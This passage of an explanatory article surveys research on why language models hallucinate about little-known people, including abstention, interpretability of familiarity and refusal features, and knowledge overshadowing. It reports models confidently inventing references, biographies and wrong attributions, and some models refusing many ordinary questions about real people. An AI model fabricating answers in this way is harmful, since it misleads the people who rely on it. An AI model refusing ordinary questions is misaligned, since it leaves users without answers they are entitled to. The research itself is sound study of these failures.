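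The models' stated confidence was still useful. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, withholding answers whose stated confidence fell below it, every model's score improved. On the hardest questions, GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for penalty size.

A high rate of abstention does not prove that a model follows the rule either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the option to abstain but ignored the threshold.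 Larger models may behave differently, but *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty is only in the prompt, and reports better results from building it into the training rewards.

Models have some internal measure of confidence that affects whether they answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and recorded how confident four models were before offering them the option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic. The researchers then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it processed a question. Pushing the activity towards the pattern typical of confident answers made the model abstain less, and pushing it the other way made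 it abstain more.

So these models have some estimate of their chance of being right to compare with a threshold, but they do not reliably use the threshold they are given. The estimate may also be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, points out that the rule gives a model an incentive but no information about how likely it is to be right.

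### What the argument leaves unexplained

The assumption of error-free training text makes the mathematical result stronger, since mistakes in the text would normally add to the model's errors. Two other assumptions matter more. The one-off-fact estimate is an average that assumes people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the real error rate will be lower, and if they ask about their colleagues and suppliers, it will be higher. The estimate also treats each answer as random, which is reasonable for birthdays, but a model can often guess someone's nationality from their name.

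The theorem's reliance on calibration is a more serious limit, because calibration is a property of pretrained models and most people use fine-tuned ones. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. If a model is not calibrated, the theorem does not guarantee that it will make errors. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that a finished chatbot *should* be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should say "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date.

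The estimate also doesn't explain errors about well-documented facts. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Few of them should be one-off facts, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues raise this puzzle themselves and suggest that the model may store such facts less reliably than a simple database of titles would. That may well be right, but it explains little about what goes wrong inside the model. An explanation is also missing for the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where the model has the fact but produces it only when someone rewords the question.

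The argument about tests is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one check. It does not show how often developers have rejected such methods for that reason, or how much less today's chatbots would guess if the leaderboards changed.

Tests are probably not the only incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, whose ratings guide reinforcement learning and who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

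### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers think that no change to training or testing could completely eliminate hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the best-known argument for this view. It uses a function $f$ that gives the correct output for every possible question, and defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of $f$.

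Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation. They number all language models of the kind now in use, at every stage of their training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. They then define the correct answers so that $f(s_0)$ differs from $h_0$'s answer to $s_0$, $f(s_1)$ differs from $h_1$'s answer to $s_1$, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If $f(s_i)$ instead differs from the answers that all the models up to $h_i$ give to $s_i$, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

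The logic is sound, but the proof defines "truth" specifically to contradict the models' answers, whereas a real fact, such as a person's birthday, doesn't depend on what models would say. Xu and colleagues say their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing abilities, and where McClintick works is surely one of those. They also say the theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a search engine.

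Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. An infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. For instance, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as you like, given some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. They conclude that if a chatbot hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm. This result helps only modestly with questions about little-known people, since the necessary data may not exist.

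OpenAI's preprint replies more simply that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. On this view, errors are inevitable only for pretrained models. Xu and colleagues had already accepted that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argued that once it answers a question outside its training data, there is some possible set of correct answers on which it is wrong. That is true, but a model only has to be right about the actual world.

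*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that a program that is never wrong must sometimes abstain on questions that have a definite answer. This applies to questions about a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. No computer program can say "yes" to every statement that the system proves and "no" to every statement that it disproves, even if it may reply "I don't know" to all the others. For simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer everything correctly. Imamura stresses that the result does not predict how often real chatbots hallucinate.

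The disagreement is partly about what "inevitable" means. Everyone in this debate accepts that a system that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong. A system that may decline can avoid false answers by answering fewer questions, and the better it can tell what it knows, the fewer it has to decline. When asked about McClintick, it would have to recognize that her name is unfamiliar even though it looks almost exactly like a famous one.

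## How does a model recognise a name and tell it from another?

The surnames McClintick and McClintock start with the same two tokens, "Mc" and "Clint", as many other names do, and differ only in the last. In its early layers, a model combines these tokens and uses the surrounding words to distinguish people or places that share a name. It also adds facts about whoever the name seems to belong to. Attention later carries the requested fact to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

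### Putting the pieces together

Researchers call the combining of tokens *detokenisation*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reviews some early evidence for it. One model had neurons (single numbers inside its feed-forward blocks) that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokeniser had split the word into "Libert" and "arian". Other researchers found that early layers build a representation of a whole name, such as "Beats Music".

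The combined representation appears at the name's last token, which is "ick" in "McClintick". Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so no earlier token can take in the whole name. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the feed-forward blocks supply a representation of the whole word, which then appears at the word's last token.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) swapped internal activity between paired texts and located this process in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Across twelve models, the process took between one and ten layers, depending on how the model encodes the order of tokens. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from early-layer activity alone, whether a model had combined the pieces successfully. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random successful case higher than a random failed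 one, was 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Two Georgias

When several entities share a name, a model cannot tell them apart by spelling alone. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, studied how well five models (GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) separate such entities. They used about 30,000 sentences containing 602 ambiguous names, with each mention labelled as one of 1,386 entities. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state are mixed together at the input but form separate groups by layer 8.

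To put a number on this, Sakata and colleagues averaged the representations of each entity's mentions to find a centre for that entity. They then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Let $M_e$ be the mentions that really refer to entity $e$, $C_e$ the mentions nearest to its centre, and $N$ the total number of mentions. Then

$$P=\frac1N\sum_e \max_{e'}|C_e\cap M_{e'}|,\qquad I=\frac1N\sum_e |C_e\cap M_e|,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PI}{P+I}.$$

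The purity $P$ is low when the groups mix entities, and the inverse purity $I$ is low when mentions lie nearest to another entity's centre. Suppose there are ten mentions of Georgia the country and ten of Georgia the state. If nine of the country's mentions and seven of the state's lie nearest to their own centre, both measures are 16/20, so $F_1$ is 0.8.

The researchers measured how ambiguous a name is by its entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the name's mentions that refer to entity $i$. In one of their examples, "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of only 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" means the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives 1.20. The published separation score is the area under the curve of $F_1$ plotted against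 ambiguity. A score of 0.87 therefore means that $F_1$ stays high as names become more ambiguous, not that 87 per cent of mentions are in the right group.

For Llama 2 7B, this score rises from 0.38 at the input to 0.81 at the first layer and 0.87 at layer 8. The best scores of the five models range from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.89 for the larger Llama 2.

A score of 0.87 is less impressive than it looks, because giving each mention its own random list of numbers already scores 0.67. A fixed list for each name, whatever the context, scores 0.38, the same as the model's input layer. The researchers also fed in every sentence twice and measured the name's second appearance. In "Georgia's capital is Tbilisi", nothing before the name shows which Georgia it is, but by the second appearance the model has already processed "Tbilisi". A chatbot usually gets a question only once. If the user writes "Who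 is Barbara McClintick, the plant pathologist?", the description comes after the surname, so it can affect the representations of later tokens but not that of the surname.

Models also have to recognise one entity under different names. This is harder when the names look very different, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where they were based, using several names for each. The model gave 1934 as the founding year of the "Red Crescent Society" and 1919 for the "Red Crescent". On average, its most common answer accounted for 71 per cent of replies when an organisation's names were similar, but 39 per cent when they were very different.

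In another experiment, they took the representation of a name such as "San Diego" from a sentence and substituted it for an "X" in a new prompt. The prompt asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities X referred to, and the wrong option was always the entity with the most similar representation, such as San Francisco. The model chose correctly up to 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Moving a representation into a new prompt may lose some information, but the result suggests that the most similar entities are still easy to confuse. The data included only entities with at least five mentions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people as obscure as McClintick.

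### From the name to the fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, get from a name to a fact. When the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", feed-forward blocks in the early layers add information about the company to the representation of "Music", the last token of its name. The words "is owned by" pass on the type of fact needed. In later layers, attention extracts "Apple" from the information stored at "Music" and carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

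In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 models follow a similar route. They used activation patching, running each model on one prompt about an entity it knew and another about an entity it did not. They then copied parts of the internal activity from the first run into the second and checked which parts restored the right answer. Early attention gathered the name at its last token, and a few specialised parts of later attention moved facts from there to the end of the prompt.

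Models differ in which components they rely on most to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks play a key part in GPT-style models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention.

On either account, an error in the early layers could affect everything that follows. If the representation of "ick" in "McClintick" is too similar to that of "ock" in "McClintock", later attention could work correctly and still retrieve McClintock's Nobel Prize.

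### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model registers that it can recall facts about an entity. They prompted Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

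The difficulty is that a representation mixes many kinds of information in the same few thousand numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, small network that learns to take this mixture apart. It rewrites a representation $x$ as a sum of a few *directions* from a large dictionary:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a fixed pattern across the numbers, $a_j$ measures how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the loss

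$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the number of directions in use. The autoencoder therefore has to reproduce the representation accurately with as few directions as possible. In practice, many of the resulting directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

The autoencoder was trained without labels for known and unknown entities, so the researchers counted how often each direction was active at the last token of each kind of name and looked for the largest differences. To find general signals rather than one specific to basketball players, they judged each direction by the category in which it separated known from unknown names least well. The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active for the known names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the unknown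 names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Changing "Michael Jordan" to "Michael Joordan" was enough to make the name unfamiliar, so a model may also be able to tell McClintick from similar names. But these are selected examples, and they don't test whether a model can tell Michael Jordan from a real person with a similar name.

They then strengthened each direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a vector along it about twice as large as the representation itself. With the "unknown" direction strengthened, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" direction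 was strengthened. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" direction also reduced later attention to the name, so it could interfere with recall as well as encourage a refusal. The autoencoders had learned these directions from the pretrained model, but the directions also worked in the chat version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have linked refusals to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

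### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity down into features, which are similar to the directions above, and tracked which features activate or suppress others.

One of their examples was Michael Batkin, a name Haiku did not recognise. Haiku continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", but when they asked it the question as a chatbot, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

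In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested doubt.

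The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher. This helps explain why chatbots invent references even for prominent authors. The name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model cannot recall any of the author's papers.

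The researchers acknowledged that they had found only part of the mechanism. The artificial changes often had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Does the model normally use these signals?

A very large push along a direction can change a model's behaviour through routes it never normally uses. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the directions from Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the original results, in which the directions distinguished known from unknown entities and a strong push produced many more refusals, but they found that a push within the normal range had almost no effect.

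| Change to the "unknown" direction | Change in abstention on unknown entities |
|---|---|
| Strong push, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| Raised far above its normal range, at the name's last token only | +12.0 points |
| Raised to a high but normal value, at the name's last token only | +1.5 points |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Che and Li also tested pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model answered correctly 11 percentage points more often with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole representation from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the strength of the "known" direction recovered none. So the useful information was in the representation at the name, but not in that one direction.

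They also tried a simpler method, using the average difference between the representations of known and unknown entities as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known entity the value of an unknown one along this direction reproduced 89 per cent of the normal difference in abstention. The reverse removed only 7 per cent of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27 and 61 per cent respectively. Familiarity seems to affect refusals, but no single direction accounts for the effect in both models.

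Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a classifier could perfectly separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". But when they pushed the model along a direction that also separated the two sets perfectly, it refused less often.

Google's Gemma 4 gives a more favourable result. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each family, classifiers distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Spelling alone gave 0.79, so part of the signal may reflect what Polish names look like.

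Of these four models, only Gemma 4 12B declined to answer, in 44 per cent of its responses about real entities and 62 per cent about invented ones. Pushing it towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing it towards "familiar" cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. As in the earlier work, these were large artificial changes, and Brzezinka notes that they do not prove that the model's own refusals work this way.

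The other three models, from the Qwen3, Bielik and PLLuM families, never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each. Their internal activity differed between familiar and unfamiliar names, but this had no visible effect on whether they answered. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar divide among models asked about people of varying prominence. Some often said they did not know the person, while others always produced a confident biography.

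A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Gemma 4 refused 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about cities, which looks more like caution about biographies than a test of knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two-thirds of them wrong.

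Kazei also found a direction that made this model start most of its wrong answers like refusals, often with the word "As". Only about a third of these replies went on to refuse, and forcing the model to begin that way worked just as well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how a reply opens rather than what the model can recall.

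All these experiments used small or older models. Outsiders need a model's weights to inspect its internal activity, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The companies may have trained these models to make much better use of familiarity, but the experiments above cannot show whether they did.

### A familiar name can still be the wrong one

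Even a perfect familiarity signal would not show which of two namesakes a user means. If a prompt begins with "Michael Jordan", the representation at "Jordan", and therefore any signal at that token, is the same for the basketball player and the Berkeley professor, because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. Words before the name can separate the two men, and words after it can still influence the answer.

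*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) shows this with historical figures from the Mongol world. Five of its test items each pair two different people with identical names. Given only the names, five models got none of the 25 answers right. When they also received evidence from historical sources, they got 24 right and abstained on the other. The sources gave details that the spelling could not, such as dates, family ties and political setting.

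Familiarity is also weak evidence that the model has learned the particular fact. One of Kazei's questions is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The terms in the question are well known, but the answer, Rod Steiger, is obscure, and Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

McClintick presents a different problem because her name differs from McClintock's, so a model could in principle tell them apart at the last token. If it does, and fine-tuning has connected unfamiliar names to refusals, it should decline to answer. If it treats her name as a misspelling of McClintock's, the familiarity signal will respond to McClintock and suppress the refusal that would have prevented the error.

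## Why does an answer end up about the wrong person, term or subject?

Elon Ganor is a photo artist who has founded several tech companies. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues gave a language model a description of him, and the model assigned a far higher probability to "Elon Musk" than to "Elon Ganor". Much of the description also fits Musk, whose name appears far more often in training text.

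To see where the answer came from, the researchers checked which vocabulary words best matched the model's representation at the end of the prompt, layer by layer. By the final layer, words connected with Musk dominated. They describe this as a drift, in which several readings remain possible in the early layers and the later layers settle on the one that training text has reinforced most.

When a model invents the birthday of a little-known person, it usually hasn't learned the date. In the Ganor case, the prompt described the right man, but a stronger association still determined the answer. A stronger association can also override the right fact when that fact is in the model's weights.

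### Two associations, one answer

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the musician linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to an act called All-Stars. Both men were linked to the label, but only Clapton was linked to All-Stars, so the correct answer was Stewart. The model answered Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that training text connects the label much more strongly with Clapton, and that this connection outweighed the clause that ruled him out.

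They call a learned association that leads to an answer a *key*. Let $k_r$ be the key that leads to the right answer, $k_w$ the key that leads to the wrong one, and $x$ the question. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x\mid k_r)}{P(x\mid k_w)} .$$

The first ratio compares how common the two associations are in the training text, and the second compares how well the question fits each one.

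This calculation for McClintick uses invented numbers and treats the two sides as equal. Suppose a model has learned about both women from training data with 500 passages about McClintock for each one about McClintick. The first ratio is then 1/500. The spelling in a bare question such as "Who is Barbara McClintick?" might fit the pathologist 20 times better than the geneticist, whose name people sometimes misspell. The odds of the right answer are then 20/500, or 1 to 25, which is a probability of about 4 per cent. If the user adds that she is a plant pathologist who works on barley rust, the question might fit her 2,000 times better. The odds rise to 4 to 1, and the probability to 80 per cent.

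The formula assumes that only two associations matter, that each reliably leads to its own answer, and that the fit between a question and an association depends on how often the two occurred together in pretraining. Tong and colleagues present it as a conditional model and do not claim that frequency in training text alone makes one answer more likely than another.

### Changing how often a model reads a fact

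To test the first ratio, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people, along with their institutions and awards, so that they could control how often each association appeared in training. Each person appeared in 40 training sentences. In every pair, one institution had a stronger link with the first person and another had a stronger link with the second. At the lowest "dose", the strong and weak links each appeared in 2 of a person's 40 sentences. At the highest dose, the strong link appeared in 28 and the weak link still in 2.

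The test prompt then gave both people's biographies and a question. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it couldn't distinguish the two people, but other facts in them answered the question. The researchers measured how much the wrong name's likelihood rose relative to the right name's when the shared institution was the one more strongly linked to the wrong person, compared with when it was the other institution.

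| Model | Equal exposure | Highest dose | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

These are differences in average log-probability per token of the name. Changing the institution multiplied the wrong name's relative probability by about 1.8 per token for Ministral (a difference of 0.564), but only by about 1.07 for Llama. The slope is the change from the lowest to the highest dose along a fitted line, and it was positive in all nine runs (three for each model).

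This is good evidence that exposure alone can shift a model towards one person, even when the clue that triggers the shift is logically irrelevant. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it varied tenfold among models of similar size. The researchers trained only the last few layers of finished models, and pretraining may work differently.

In another experiment, they took 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly, each with one phrase that favoured the wrong person and one that favoured the right person. They blanked out a phrase by replacing its input numbers with an average over the model's vocabulary, then had the model answer the question ten times.

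| Phrase blanked out | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong person | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right person | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Blanking out an unrelated phrase of the same length as the misleading one left the share of right answers at 38.0 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer was Stephen Hawking, but the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" was so strongly associated with Peter Higgs that the model ranked him above Hawking. Removing the phrase put Hawking first.

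Correct answers depend on such phrases too. Blanking out a keyword shifted the model's preference about as much on questions it had answered correctly as on those it had got wrong. But strong phrases pulled in opposite directions more often for wrong answers, in 19.3 per cent of pairs compared with 13.7 per cent for correct ones.

### Knowing both facts and still choosing wrongly

The explanation matters only if models make mistakes about facts they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The researchers also asked the models about that fact separately for each scientist. The models could not search the web.

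| Model and effort | Wrong | Wrong when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
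| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |

Between about a third and four-fifths of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight set-ups made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 per cent. So the models could compare two people well enough when given the facts, but had more trouble recalling the decisive fact and using it in the same step.

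More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with the others. The researchers deliberately chose scientists who are easy to confuse, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models confuse people in ordinary use.

Hu and colleagues found that every model had a lower error rate when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one, which was the case in 61 per cent of questions. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2 at high effort got 8.2 per cent of those questions wrong, compared with 13.5 per cent of the rest. One possible reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including facts that would rule them out.

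This is consistent with the formula, because its associations are between a person and something specific, such as an award or a university. But it means that how often a name appears is a poor predictor of which pairs a model will mix up, so the McClintick calculation, which used total passages as a stand-in, is too simple.

Fame may matter more when the question does not name the candidates. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) describes how a model asked who directed a little-known film may name a better-known director or someone who often appears alongside the film. Of the paper's three measures of popularity, the one most strongly linked to accuracy was how often the subject of a question and the right answer appeared together.

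### Knowledge overshadowing

Competing associations can also make a model ignore part of a question. In 2024 researchers asked OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training text had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*. A question contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$, and the model answers almost as if $B$ were missing:

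$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A).$$

In the example, $A$ is "AI scientist" and $B$ is "female". The result is often a false statement that combines parts of true ones.

The OLMo case could simply reflect missing knowledge, so they also fine-tuned models on invented facts that included the right answers to the rare questions. For each set, one kind of fact appeared 10 to 100 times as often as another. They then counted how often a model answered a rare question with the common answer, and divided this by how often it gave that answer to the common question, where it was right. If a model does the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, the relative rate is 75 per cent. These are the relative rates for Llama 2 7B:

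| Type of question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Questions with "not" had the highest rates, which fits the Clapton example, where the decisive clause was also a negative.

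A year later the team proposed a law for such errors. For *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), they trained models from scratch on random strings of tokens, so that nothing else the models had read could interfere. The relative rate $R$ followed three formulas, each obtained by varying one quantity and holding the other two constant:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

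- $P$ is how many times as often the common fact appears as the rare one.
- $L$ is the length of the wording that both questions share plus the part that distinguishes them, divided by the length of the distinguishing part.
- $S$ is the number of weights in the model.
- The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

Given the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", one model answered "Kim Jong Un". Every word except "singer" would also fit a prompt about him, so $L$ is $(6+1)/1 = 7$. Adding more words that fit him would raise $L$ and the predicted error rate.

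If the error rate grows with the logarithm of $P$, each doubling of $P$ should add the same amount to it. The 2024 figures follow this pattern only roughly. For questions about when an event happened, raising the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 percentage points, and raising it from 50:1 to 100:1 added 11.7. For questions with "not", the increases were 4.7 and 1.5. The 2025 paper reports that its formulas predicted the error rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8 per cent. The formulas can hold only within some range, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

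The claim that larger models are more prone to this problem is the most surprising, because larger models usually know more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better, and so more easily apply common patterns to rare exceptions. In the 2024 tests on random strings, the difference was modest. Averaged over the four ratios, the relative rate was 77 per cent for a Pythia model with 160 million weights and 82 per cent for one with 2.8 billion. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, so the results don't establish that today's largest chatbots are especially prone to the problem.

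Large models do make such errors, though. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

They also tried to reverse the effect while a model is answering. Their method, CoDA, removes a word from the prompt $X$ to make a shorter prompt $X'$. It then scores each likely answer $y$ by

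$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X').$$

In an invented example, removing "African" from the question "Who is a very famous African researcher in machine learning?" raises Bengio's probability from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers an African researcher's from 0.1 to 0.01. Dividing each answer's probability with the word by its probability without it gives 0.8 for Bengio and 10 for the African researcher, so CoDA picks the African researcher. To keep out absurd answers, it considers only those with at least a hundredth of the top answer's probability. On the team's own questions about when events happened, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B's chat version from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent. This is further evidence that the neglected word influenced the model's probabilities, though too little to change the answer.

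### Why these errors escape detection

A developer could catch many errors by checking a model's confidence or internal activity if the model were less confident when it was wrong. This check works better for guesses than for errors based on real associations. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for years, and many texts mention him and the city together.

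Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated the two kinds of error. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the name to the words after it and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant the model had relied heavily on what it associated with the name. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 *unassociated* ones. Since the threshold was high, the unassociated errors probably include some that relied partly on the name.

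They then tested five ways of telling errors from correct answers. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Representation of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

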